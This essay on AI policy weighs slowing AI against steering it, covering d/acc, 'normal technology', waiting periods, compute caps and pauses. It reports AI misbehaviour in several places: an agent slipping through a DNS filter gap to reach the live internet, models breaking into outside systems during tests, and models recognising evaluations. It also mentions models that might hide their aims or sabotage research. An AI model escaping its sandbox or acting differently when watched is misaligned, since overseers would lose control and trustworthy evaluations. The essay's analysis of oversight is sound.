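Delaying AI can benefit people alive today even if it doesn't make AI any safer. If there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone, postponing it by a year gives each person an average of one-tenth of an extra year, or about five weeks. If AI would have prevented half of the deaths that year and given each person saved another ten years, the delay takes away an average of about two weeks per person. On these assumptions, people gain by waiting. If AI would let people live for centuries, each preventable death during the delay would take away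 far more years, and people would lose by waiting.

People who decide only for themselves may accept more risk than is rational for society as a whole. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should take even bigger risks. An ageing founder who hopes that AI will cure old age has a strong personal reason to hurry, and does not bear the loss to generations who would never be born. Binder worries that better safety techniques may not always help, since a developer who would have held back at a risk of 50 per cent might go ahead once the techniques had reduced it to 20.

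## Can a technology be steered without being slowed?

A technology can be steered to some extent without being slowed. Governments can pay for vaccines, clean air and safer software without holding anything else back, and all of these would make rapid progress in AI less dangerous. But some defences take longer to develop than the dangers they guard against, and most people who want to steer AI would slow some part of it if the defences were not ready in time.

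### Changing the order of arrival

Advocates of differential technology development usually want to both speed up technologies that reduce risk and hold back those that increase it. For example, a government might pay for better detection of new diseases while restricting experiments that make viruses more dangerous. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues credit the idea to Bostrom and explore when it could work in practice.

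The aim is to shorten the time between the arrival of a danger and that of a defence. Suppose a dangerous ability will arrive in two years and the defence in five, leaving the world exposed for three years. If public money can bring the defence forward by two years, one year of exposure remains. Delaying the danger by a year would remove that too.

Developing a defence a year sooner shortens the time people are exposed to a danger as much as delaying the dangerous technology by a year, and it doesn't postpone any benefits that technology might have. So it makes sense to start by speeding up the defence. But money can speed it up only so far, because drug trials and new factories take time however well funded they are. Once that limit is reached, the only way to shorten the exposure further is to slow the dangerous technology.

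### Buterin's d/acc

The best-known programme of this kind is d/acc, from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. The "d" stands for decentralised, democratic, differential and defensive. Buterin (2025) explains the combination in *d/acc* by asking what goes wrong when people drop part of it.

Accelerating everything while ignoring defence gives attackers the upper hand, and sooner or later there is a catastrophe or somebody takes permanent power by offering protection. A central authority put in charge of building defences may itself become the danger. Buterin's example is the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air. Giving up on acceleration sacrifices the benefits of growth and lets whoever cheats most get ahead.

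Buterin would speed up work in several fields. He favours fighting disease with wastewater monitoring, air filters and vaccines that anyone can make from published instructions. He would protect computers with secure hardware and formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a program does what its designers intended. To protect public debate, he likes prediction markets and Community Notes, the system that lets X users attach corrections to posts. He also values solar panels and batteries because they make people less dependent on a central grid.

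For AI itself, he wants developers to build tools that respond closely to their users instead of highly autonomous agents. The industry has since moved toward such agents, so following this part of the programme would now mean holding back a profitable product.

### Who would pay for defence?

Companies underinvest in many of these defences because most of the benefit goes to people who never pay for them. Buterin has worked on ways to fund such public goods without letting officials choose the winners. In one of them, quadratic funding, a project that receives individual gifts c₁, c₂ and so on ends up with

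(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)².

A hundred people who give $1 each therefore raise $10,000 for their project, while one person who gives $100 raises only $100. A donor or government pays the difference, or part of it if the matching fund is too small. Buterin concedes that these schemes often became popularity contests, which left little money for obscure software that many other programs depend on.

Under his newer proposal, deep funding, jurors compare two projects at a time, because people are bad at valuing anything very large. In one study he cites, people offered about $80 to save birds whether the number was 2,000 or 200,000. AI models then compete to fill in the comparisons the jurors did not make, and the mixture of models that best matches the jurors' answers determines the payments. This could work well for software, but refitting the ventilation of every school in a country would take far more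 money and would probably require taxes.

Private money has started to flow into defensive technology. Entrepreneur First, a start-up incubator, launched a programme inspired by Buterin's original essay on the subject, according to the podcast 80,000 Hours. OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* describes plans to support protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and medical countermeasures, and to help secure organisations that cannot afford much cyber defence.

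Governments can do more to encourage a technology by promising to buy it. In July 2020 the United States agreed to pay Pfizer and BioNTech $1.95 billion for 100 million doses of a Covid vaccine if regulators authorised it. The companies had a guaranteed customer, and taxpayers would have owed nothing for those doses if the vaccine had failed. A government could also promise to buy virus detectors, or rent only offices that meet a standard for clean air.

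Buterin's other instrument is liability, which makes people pay for the harm they cause. He would start with the users of AI, since they decide how to use it, and add the companies that build and supply it because users may have no money. He also suggests holding the owners of equipment liable if an AI system hacks it and uses it to do catastrophic harm, which would give owners such as power companies a reason to improve their security.

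Liability is weak against the largest harms. A company with $10 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage can pay for only 1 per cent of it, so it has much less reason to be careful than the size of the harm warrants. Liability also would not restrain armed forces, which Buterin thinks are the most likely source of a disaster with superintelligent AI. A hospital that pays damages after a break-in has less money for security, so poorer organisations would need help before liability applied to them.

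### An engineered epidemic

Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that could have been five times worse than Covid. Laboratories sequence the virus, and within a day people can update their pocket air testers to detect it. Instructions for making a vaccine follow within weeks. Filters already clean the air in most buildings. Sixty per cent of people wear a mask when their tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected, and the outbreak is over two months later.

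A simple calculation shows why these defences work better together. An epidemic shrinks when each infected person passes the disease to fewer than one other person on average. If that number would be R₀ without any precautions, it becomes roughly

R = R₀ × (1 − f) × (1 − c × e),

where *f* is the share of infections that clean air prevents, *c* is the share of people who cooperate, and *e* is how far cooperation cuts the infections they pass on. Suppose clean air prevents 40 per cent of infections, and the 60 per cent who cooperate pass on 80 per cent fewer. A disease with an R₀ of 3 then has an R of 0.94 and dies out. With clean air alone R would be 1.8, and with cooperation alone it would be about 1.6, so the disease would spread in both cases.

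Somebody designing a weapon might choose a more infectious virus. If R₀ is 10, the same precautions only reduce R to about 3.1, but they still slow the spread. After five rounds of infection, a single case leads to about 300 new ones instead of 100,000, which gives doctors longer to prepare a vaccine.

The vaccine is the least convincing part of the story. Scientists designed Covid vaccines within days of seeing the genome, but no large Western country authorised one until about eleven months later, after trials and a huge manufacturing effort. Releasing a vaccine within weeks would require either better ways to test it or regulators willing to accept far less testing. Filters avoid this problem because they work against airborne diseases that nobody has identified yet. But they do little against diseases spread by touch or insects, and building owners have to install them before an outbreak.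 If refitting a country's buildings takes ten years and AI can help an amateur make a virus two years from now, most people won't have filters in time.

### When attack and defence use the same tool

An air filter is easy to classify as defensive, but many AI capabilities serve attackers and defenders equally well. A model that finds flaws in software helps engineers repair them and criminals exploit them. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the example of phishing, in which a fraudster tricks an employee by email. The fraudster may ask a model to summarise a public profile and then write a persuasive message. Both requests are innocent, and neither shows whether the message is for marketing or theft. If nobody can separate defensive AI from offensive AI, speeding up one will speed up the other.

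Kapoor and Narayanan answer that what matters is whether attackers or defenders gain more. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they point to fuzzers, programs that feed odd inputs into software until it breaks. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone can download them, but they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems.

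That is a good precedent, but whether it holds depends on how thoroughly defenders use the tool. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of finding each one. If defenders repair 90 first, the attacker still has a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one of the remaining ten. If they repair 99, the chance falls to 10 per cent. Google may manage that, but a small hospital with old software and no security staff probably will not, even with the same AI model.

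Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI could upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a time, as the internet did when 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites. They want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, and rewards for experts who report flaws in systems outside the technology industry. In biology, they would put controls on the physical steps an attacker needs, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials.

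They also say that testing models before release, if done well, could give defenders more time to prepare. This is a sensible answer to the dual-use problem, but it depends on delaying access for everyone else.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI as a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity or the internet. They stress in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and adopting those products. They expect the large economic effects to take decades because adoption is slow, however quickly the methods improve.

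Electric power took nearly 40 years after Edison's first generating station to show up in productivity figures. Factory owners gained little from swapping a steam engine for an electric motor, and the large gains came after they rearranged the whole factory around production lines and trained workers differently. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because companies could not let an unsafe car learn by crashing.

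Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should regulate how people use AI, sector by sector, and should build resilience, which is society's capacity to absorb shocks and limit damage. They recommend early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and support for a free press, all of which would help however AI develops. They reject nonproliferation, meaning attempts to keep powerful AI in few hands by licensing developers or banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They argue that such rules would be hard to enforce and would leave society relying on a single safeguard.

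They later acknowledged that slow adoption does not hold back attackers. It may not prevent loss of control either. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative" and expect organisations to test a system in minor roles before trusting it with important ones. But Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during security tests, before any customer was involved, so rules about adoption would not have prevented those incidents.

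Narayanan and Kapoor also ask policymakers to prefer measures that do no harm if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. Most of their proposals pass this test, but their cautious support for open models does not. They admit that open release could make a superintelligent system harder to control, and they want governments to be ready to change course, but nobody can recall the copies of a powerful model once a company has published it.

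*AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects the premise that AI is a normal technology but accepts that the policies based on it may be right anyway. It argues that if AI is unusually dangerous, it is even more important not to slow defenders down while adversaries improve their attacks. So people who disagree about the nature of AI can still agree on building defences.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, develop the position by charting opinions according to how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles between a new capability and its effects. They think too few people take both seriously. Many heads of AI companies expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles, and some of the industry's harshest critics share that assumption, so they put all their effort into slowing the development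 of models. In the opposite corner of the chart are people who treat present institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them.

Medicine provides an example of the missing position. Enthusiasts expect AI to cure nearly all diseases quickly, and sceptics reply that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues ask how to make the trials themselves faster, for example by testing more drugs in computer simulations. Both accelerationists and people who want to slow the development of frontier models should welcome this, because faster trials would let patients benefit sooner from existing AI.

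The new essay also pays more attention to the speed of AI research. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought progress in methods was not directly relevant to AI's effects. Now, with Bommasani, they want early warning of recursive self-improvement, and they plan to keep testing whether AI agents can do open-ended research. In the first results, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. The three also grant that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time", though they object to treating the status quo as a goal in itself.

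### Slower now, faster later

In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026), Venkatesh Rao, a writer on technology and management, offers accelerationists a reason to slow down that doesn't require them to change their aims. He summarizes it by adapting a military saying: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI".

Whether that is true depends on how often haste causes a stoppage and how long the stoppage lasts. If developers work at speed *s*, have a yearly chance *p* of an accident that stops the work, and lose *k* years each time, their average speed is

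s / (1 + p × k).

Suppose developers working at full speed have a 20 per cent chance each year of an accident that leads governments to stop them for five years. Over time, they average half of full speed. If working at 80 per cent of full speed cuts the yearly chance to 5 per cent, the average rises to 64 per cent, so the slower developers get further. But if a stoppage lasts only six months, developers working at full speed average 91 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for the slower ones.

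Self-driving cars provide some evidence for the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor describe how Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and came to lead the industry in safety. Its more aggressive competitor Cruise lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. They also argue that a public backlash over safety held back the whole nuclear power industry.

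The two examples give companies different incentives. Regulators could punish Cruise without stopping Waymo, so Waymo gained from its own caution. After a nuclear accident, careful operators lost business too. If an AI accident led governments to stop every developer, a company that raced would keep the gains from its haste and share the losses with its competitors. Each company would be tempted to hurry even if Rao is right about the industry as a whole. An accelerationist who accepts Rao's argument also has a reason to slow down only as long as doing so makes AI arrive sooner overall. Someone worried about a disaster that nobody survives would want caution even if it made AI arrive later.

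Chinasa Okolo, an AI policy researcher, objects to the direction of AI more than to its pace. In the Science editorial *The paradox of AI accelerationism and the promise of public interest AI* (2025), Okolo proposes redirecting accelerationism toward progress that is more equitable, sustainable and accountable to voters, with public values guiding AI instead of private interests alone. This proposal addresses who benefits from AI, which accelerationists often overlook. A public programme could pay for a tool that helps rural nurses read scans, even if their employers could never afford it.

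Good intentions would not be enough. The developers of Golden Rice meant to give the rice away, but it still needed approval, seed growers and a way to reach poor families. Public ownership does not make a frontier model safe either, because a government laboratory that trained one for good purposes could lose control of it just as a company could.

### Where steering becomes slowing

| | Agrees with accelerationists that | Disagrees about | Would hold back |
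|---|---|---|---|
| Buterin | Growth has done great good and delay is costly | Treating all technologies alike | Highly autonomous AI, and most large-scale computing in an emergency |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Powerful AI should be widely available | Technological determinism, and leaving companies to regulate themselves | Dangerous uses, sector by sector |
| Rao | Fast progress is the goal | Haste as the way to reach it | Frontier models |
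| Okolo | Technological progress is worth promoting | Who should direct it and who should benefit | Development without public accountability |

Speeding up one technology does not have to slow another. A government that trains new engineers to install air filters takes nothing from AI laboratories. But moving the world's best AI researchers into security would take many of them away from building stronger models, and computing power used to repair software can't be used to train models. To speed the switch to electric cars, governments likewise subsidized them and limited gasoline cars.

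If liability rules were not enough, Buterin would support a "soft pause" that cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment. Manufacturers would build a chip into industrial AI hardware, and the hardware would run only if it received weekly signatures from three international bodies. The same signatures would authorise every machine, so officials could not quietly exempt their own armed forces. The plan would have to be in place years in advance because older machines would lack the chip. It would also shut down useful AI along with the dangerous kind. Buterin calls it a stopgap because he expects laptops to match what supercomputers could do about five years earlier.

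Narayanan has also accepted a pause in principle. Ajeya Cotra asked him to imagine a trial in which AI talked ordinary high school students through making smallpox. According to *A distillation of Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan*, he would support pausing development until defences were stronger, as long as open models were far enough behind for the pause to be useful. That condition is hard to meet now, since he and Kapoor put open models only months behind the best closed ones. But his objection is that a pause might not work, and that could change if the facts did.

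"Guide, do not resist" is therefore a separate position only for people who would refuse to slow anything, however far the defences had fallen behind. Others who favour steering are close to the view of Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) describes pacing as going faster when security and resilience are good enough and slower when further acceleration would overwhelm institutions. On that definition, a country that built its defences early could let AI advance faster than one that neglected them.

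## What would pacing AI consist of, and how much time would it buy?

Companies and governments could slow AI by refusing permission for dangerous models, rationing computing power for research, making developers wait before they use a new model, or pausing development entirely. Amodei hopes slowing down will give safety researchers an extra year or two. The most detailed modelling so far suggests that the waiting period he wants in American law would gain a few months, and a strict cap on computing power might gain a year.

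The 2023 open letter asked for a six-month halt. No leading company stopped, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later.

The idea came back in a milder form in late July 2026, when more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, Pacing the Frontier. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research. A week later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published a first set of designs in *How to pace the US frontier*. They think the government could make American companies slow down today with almost no preparation, though preparing would make the slowdown more effective and less costly.

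### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's September essay had three steps. Companies would let in embedded evaluators, democratic governments and industry would govern the pace of AI together, and the United States would seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. At the end of November Amodei added an outline for legislation, built on five principles:

1. *Risk assessment.* A company assesses the risks each time it starts to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and it discloses serious incidents.
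2. *Testing and auditing.* Government agencies, or outside organisations with a government licence, test every frontier model.
3. *Embedded evaluators.* Outside assessors with roughly an employee's access judge whether the company's safety practices are adequate and work as it describes.
4. *A speed limit.* A company waits 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to improve later ones, and a qualified agency can lengthen the wait.
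5. *Pacing the frontier.* Models that reach certain levels of capability go no further until safety and security have improved to match.

Anthropic has started to follow parts of this voluntarily. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company has held back model launches and given evaluators access. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in capability research. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make it work, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay.

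Amodei expects voluntary steps to spread through a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies then take more interest in those practices. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that leading speeds up the whole field. The approach also works to some extent from second place, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes that racing for first place is not worthwhile, especially since he finds Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

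### Evaluators and the power to block a model

Embedded evaluators make it harder for a company to break the other rules unnoticed, but they do not slow AI development by themselves. In November 2026, OpenAI began a pilot in which four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors work in a secure environment on the company's premises, under rules for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results.

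Those rules matter because the company hosts the evaluators who inspect it, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's study showed. An evaluator who depends on a company's goodwill for future access also has a reason to soften its criticism. A law that guaranteed access would reduce that pressure, but someone would still have to decide what the evaluators could publish.

Risk assessment can slow a company down if someone has the power to act on the result. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. Ideally these documents would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI concedes that it cannot yet make them as rigorous as those industries'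 cases, because each new level of capability brings unplanned behaviour.

Tests also lose value when a model recognises them. *Pacing will look great in most worlds* (Iyer, 2026) collects figures from the companies' own reports. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 per cent of cases, compared with 2.8 per cent for an earlier model, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 voiced such awareness in 33.8 per cent of samples. Iyer fears that pacing will appear to have worked, and that things will go badly wrong five or ten years later.

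Amodei would let the government block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. American officials have already used a cruder version of this power. In June 2026 the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days, according to *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* (Parekh, 2026). *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, with officials approving each customer's access. Restricting customers' access does little to slow research, because a company can still use a model internally to help build the next one.

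### Waiting periods

Amodei's waiting period addresses that gap. He describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used AI to filter data and speed up calculations on their chips. At the other, a model would build its successor without human involvement, and that successor would build the next. Since no natural line divides the two, he would limit how soon companies may use a new model in AI research.

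During a waiting period, a company could test and sell its new model and continue doing research with the previous one. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a California bill introduced in December 2026 would also allow developers to use the new model for safety and security work during the wait. In their August designs, Lifland and colleagues suggested a much longer wait of perhaps nine months, partly to give people more time to study a model before it was in a position to sabotage research or give its successor aims of its own.

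The wait delays progress by less than its full length, because research continues in the meantime. If the new model makes research *k* times as fast as the old one, a wait of *L* days sets the company back by

L × (1 − 1/k) days.

A 60-day wait delays later models by 12 days if the new model speeds up research by a quarter, by 30 days if it doubles the speed, and by 54 days if it makes research ten times as fast. These delays add up over successive generations of models. Each delay is short while people do most of the research, but becomes much longer once AI does most of it.

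A company could weaken the rule by releasing many small upgrades, none of which counts as "significantly" more capable than the last. It could have the new model write training data for an older one it is still allowed to use, unless the rule also covers the model's output. Or it could run the new model on unmonitored computers. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that because of such workarounds, nearly every pacing rule needs reliable records of computing power, even if the rule never mentions it.

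### Compute caps

A compute cap limits the share of a company's computing power that goes into making AI more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) imagine a company that uses 64 per cent of its computing power for capability research and 19 per cent for serving customers. Under a cap, the share for capability research might fall to 19 per cent and the share for serving customers might rise to 51 per cent.

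To check this, a company would log every job on its chips, including the person or program that started it and the data it used. It would convert different types of chip into a common unit, then sort the jobs by whether they make AI more capable. Work that improves both safety and capability would count as capability research. About every two weeks, the company would publish the totals, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from outside capability research. An independent auditor would verify this information.

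The proposal's weak point is separating capability research from other uses of computing power. In the full version, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) admit that they cannot define capability research precisely, and they worry most about companies mislabelling it or doing it on someone else's computers. They consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, but think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6 per cent of a company's total computing power, a company capped at 15 per cent might be using 21 per cent for capability research, two-fifths more than allowed.

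Cutting capability research's share of a company's computing power from 64 to 15 per cent would leave it with less than a quarter of what it had. In Cotra's square-root model of research, human researchers would work at just under half their former speed. If AI agents did all the work, progress would drop to under a quarter of its former speed, because the agents run on the same chips as the experiments. The effect would wear off as companies bought more chips. If a company's total computing power doubled every year, 15 per cent of it would equal the old 64 per cent after about two years, so regulators would have to keep lowering the cap to hold the same pace.

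It also matters where the freed computing power goes. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares taking extra computing power for safety research from customers with taking it from capability research. In his baseline case, taking it from customers, mostly at the start, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent without delaying any new capability. For someone who starts with an estimate of 25 per cent, the chance falls to 14 per cent. Cutting capability research as well lowers the risk by no more than about one further percentage point, even under the best such rule he tested. On these assumptions, extra computing power helps safety research more than extra time does, yet in Larsen and Dean's example most of the freed power goes to customers. Gan's figures depend on how much loss of service customers can tolerate and, like his earlier ones,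 on an untested assumption about how well safety research works.

### Pauses, and OpenAI's eleven days

A government could impose a full pause by requiring companies to use all their computing power for serving customers. This is the simplest rule to check, because any training would break it. Lifland and colleagues see it as a stopgap until more precise rules are ready.

A single company could also pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) describes a company that stops its capability research, moves the staff to alignment and products instead of firing them, and resumes training if its rivals do not follow. The company could define the pause in terms of its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with other companies. Irving doubts that it would be easier for companies to promise to pause if others do, because they would have to act on ambiguous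 evidence about each other.

OpenAI has paused training of its frontier models twice. The pause documented in more detail was the company's second in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. It began on 20 September 2026 with an AI agent that was training on a search task. OpenAI had routed the agent's traffic to a stored copy of the web, but the agent found a gap in the filter for DNS, the internet's address system, and reached a public chatbot. An alarm went off within 15 minutes and reached human reviewers three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报.

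OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and stopped them from using tools. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company would restart only after it had confirmed that the gap was closed and its testers had attacked the system again. ChatGPT and the service for outside developers kept running. OpenAI abandoned the run and planned a new one with more work on alignment.

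The pause ended on 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that frontier training has since lost access to the live internet, and that a central system can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

The episode is the best evidence so far that a leading company can stop its most advanced work within days while keeping its products on sale. It also exposed a flaw in OpenAI's safety case, which relied on the assumption that the model could not reach the live internet. But OpenAI paused to make repairs, under conditions it wrote itself, and decided when it had met them. Eleven days would not be enough to solve a problem with no known fix, such as a model that hides its aims.

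### What the modelling says

On 1 December 2026, the day after Amodei's essay appeared, Lifland published estimates of how much time its measures would buy. The estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of how AI speeds up AI research. The model's two main milestones are an AI as good as the best human researchers, which could fully automate AI research, and later an AI that could do nearly all white-collar work.

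| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |

The six-week delay to Anthropic's next model would push back dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days. Larsen and Dean estimate, separately and more roughly, that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year.

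The figures for waiting periods rest on generous assumptions. Lifland's estimate of 60 to 90 days assumes that the rule takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, whereas Amodei's version covers only significant ones. The 14-day estimate assumes the wait stays in force throughout the period of rapid progress, though Anthropic has promised only an experiment. All the figures are medians of wide distributions, so the real delay could easily be much shorter or longer. They also depend on the model's assumptions about how research works. If AI adds little to research, waiting periods will cause less delay, but there will also be less runaway progress to slow.

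The six-week training delay gains so little time because research continues in the meantime, and the delayed run can use better methods. Lifland thinks the model behind this estimate somewhat underestimates the effect. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. His view is compatible with the estimate, since a company can give up much of its lead while barely changing when somebody builds a dangerous model. Anthropic wanted the six weeks to secure and align one model. If that work keeps the model from being stolen, the delay will have been worthwhile even if it postpones dangerous AI by only a few days.

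The waiting period is much shorter than the year or two Amodei wants. His other measures might add more delay, particularly the power to block models, but nobody can estimate how much that power would add without knowing how often a government would use it.

### Capability thresholds or compute caps?

Amodei wants to stop models at certain levels of capability unless their safeguards have kept up. OpenAI has proposed something similar, with shared thresholds for all developers and a first check on how well people can monitor a model. The company has not said where the threshold would lie or how to pass the check, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary from ai-today.org. The AI Futures Project would start with a compute cap.

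Thresholds are attractive because they restrain only what is dangerous, whereas a cap slows research into better translation along with research into autonomous hacking. A threshold also gives companies a reason to make their models safer, since doing so lets them move faster. Lifland and colleagues accept this. Their own ideal is a ceiling on risk enforced by outside assessors, because companies would then gain from using safer methods even if those were ten times less efficient.

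They doubt that anyone can run such a system yet. Assessors would have to agree on how dangerous a model is, and METR's experience with Anthropic's staff survey shows how thin the evidence can be. The choice of ceiling matters too. Their example, a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per month, adds up to 11 per cent over a year, which few voters would knowingly accept. A company under pressure to launch could argue for months about whether its model's risk was 0.5 per cent or 2 per cent. An auditor counting chips has an easier job, although some similar disputes would arise over what counts as capability research.

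Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, would rather block companies from using dangerous models internally than shift their computing power. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, finds compute caps about as good as limits on internal use, or slightly better. A cap slows research at once, while the effect of limits on internal use grows over time, so the best policy would combine them. The post recommends pushing for whichever is clearly more feasible.

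The case for a cap is stronger for the next year or two, because a cap works even if the assessors, who have little practice, are wrong about which model is dangerous. But a cap only delays a dangerous model, and somebody must still have the power to refuse it when it arrives. Lifland supports giving the government that power, including the power to make contested judgements, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks of their own products.

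### Is it enough to slow down at home?

Amodei calls a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and companies can build it safely. In remarks that Iyer quotes, he expects most of the extra year or two to come from each side slowing itself, while the United States blocks theft and shipments of materials to China.

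Lifland disagrees with the November essay, which he reads as implying that a domestic slowdown could make the risks very small. If alignment needs many years of slower development, America's lead over China is far too short to allow for them. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.

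People disagree over China because they disagree over how long alignment will take. If two years are enough, a country with a modest lead can get much of that time on its own. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the US can slow down because it has nine times as much AI computing power as China. If alignment needs ten years, no lead is long enough. Slowing down at home would make sense on either view, partly because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy.

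### Would a pause end progress, or store up a sudden jump?

One objection to pausing AI is that progress would never recover. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on only two things, the steady improvement of chips and the rapid growth of investment. Investment depends on momentum, debt prices and market sentiment, and investors scare easily, as the recent turmoil over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, showed. A pause would therefore probably bring an "AI winter", leaving only the slow improvement of chips. wolajacy thinks never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

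The opposite objection is that a pause would build up an overhang. Suppose the computing power available for training grows fourfold a year, and companies stop training for a year but keep buying chips and improving their methods. Their next models could then use four times the computing power of the last ones. AI would end up roughly where it would have been without the pause, but in one leap, with no intermediate models for researchers to learn from.

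A pause could create an overhang of unused chips or drive investors away, but it cannot fully do both, because chips pile up only if somebody keeps paying for them. A pause of a few months is more likely to create an overhang, because companies order chips well in advance and would expect to use them soon. A pause of several years is more likely to drive investors away.

A compute cap lets companies keep earning money by using their chips to serve customers, which reduces much of the worry about investment. But a company could move those chips back to research soon after the cap ended. A government could prevent a sudden jump by raising the cap gradually. At five percentage points a quarter, going from 15 per cent back to 64 would take about two and a half years. With a waiting period, the jump would be small because companies would be holding back only the latest two or three months of improvement.

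Mild pacing has not yet deterred investors. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day it announced its 14-day wait and six-week delay, according to Reuters, cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. One morning's trading is weak evidence of how investors would react to a real halt, but it suggests that some restraint is compatible with raising money.

In *Live disagreements with people around me* (KatjaGrace, 2026), Katja Grace says she thinks a permanent stop is unlikely. She compares people who worry about one to someone on fire who does not want the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. If AI is as useful as its supporters believe, later generations will not forget about it. History mostly supports her view. Funding for AI research collapsed in the mid-1970s and again in the late 1980s, and the field took years to recover each time, but it did recover.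 Biologists resumed work on recombinant DNA after a seven-month pause, and the American government lifted its pause on dangerous virus experiments after three years.

Nuclear power is the difficult case, because construction in the United States has never returned to its old pace. But utilities there could burn coal and gas instead, while a country that wanted what advanced AI could do might have no substitute. wolajacy's argument about momentum is a good reason to expect a slow and expensive restart after a long pause. Showing that AI would never be built would require an explanation of why every government and investor would keep declining something so valuable for centuries.

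## Would a slowdown hold if rivals did not join?

A country that slows AI development on its own uses up its lead over its rivals, and the United States' lead is probably a matter of months. The United States could slow down for longer without falling behind only if China slowed down too. Whether either government would slow down depends on how dangerous it thinks AI is and how far it trusts the other. By early December 2026, the two governments had agreed to talk about AI's risks, but not to limit how fast anyone develops it.

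### The race argument

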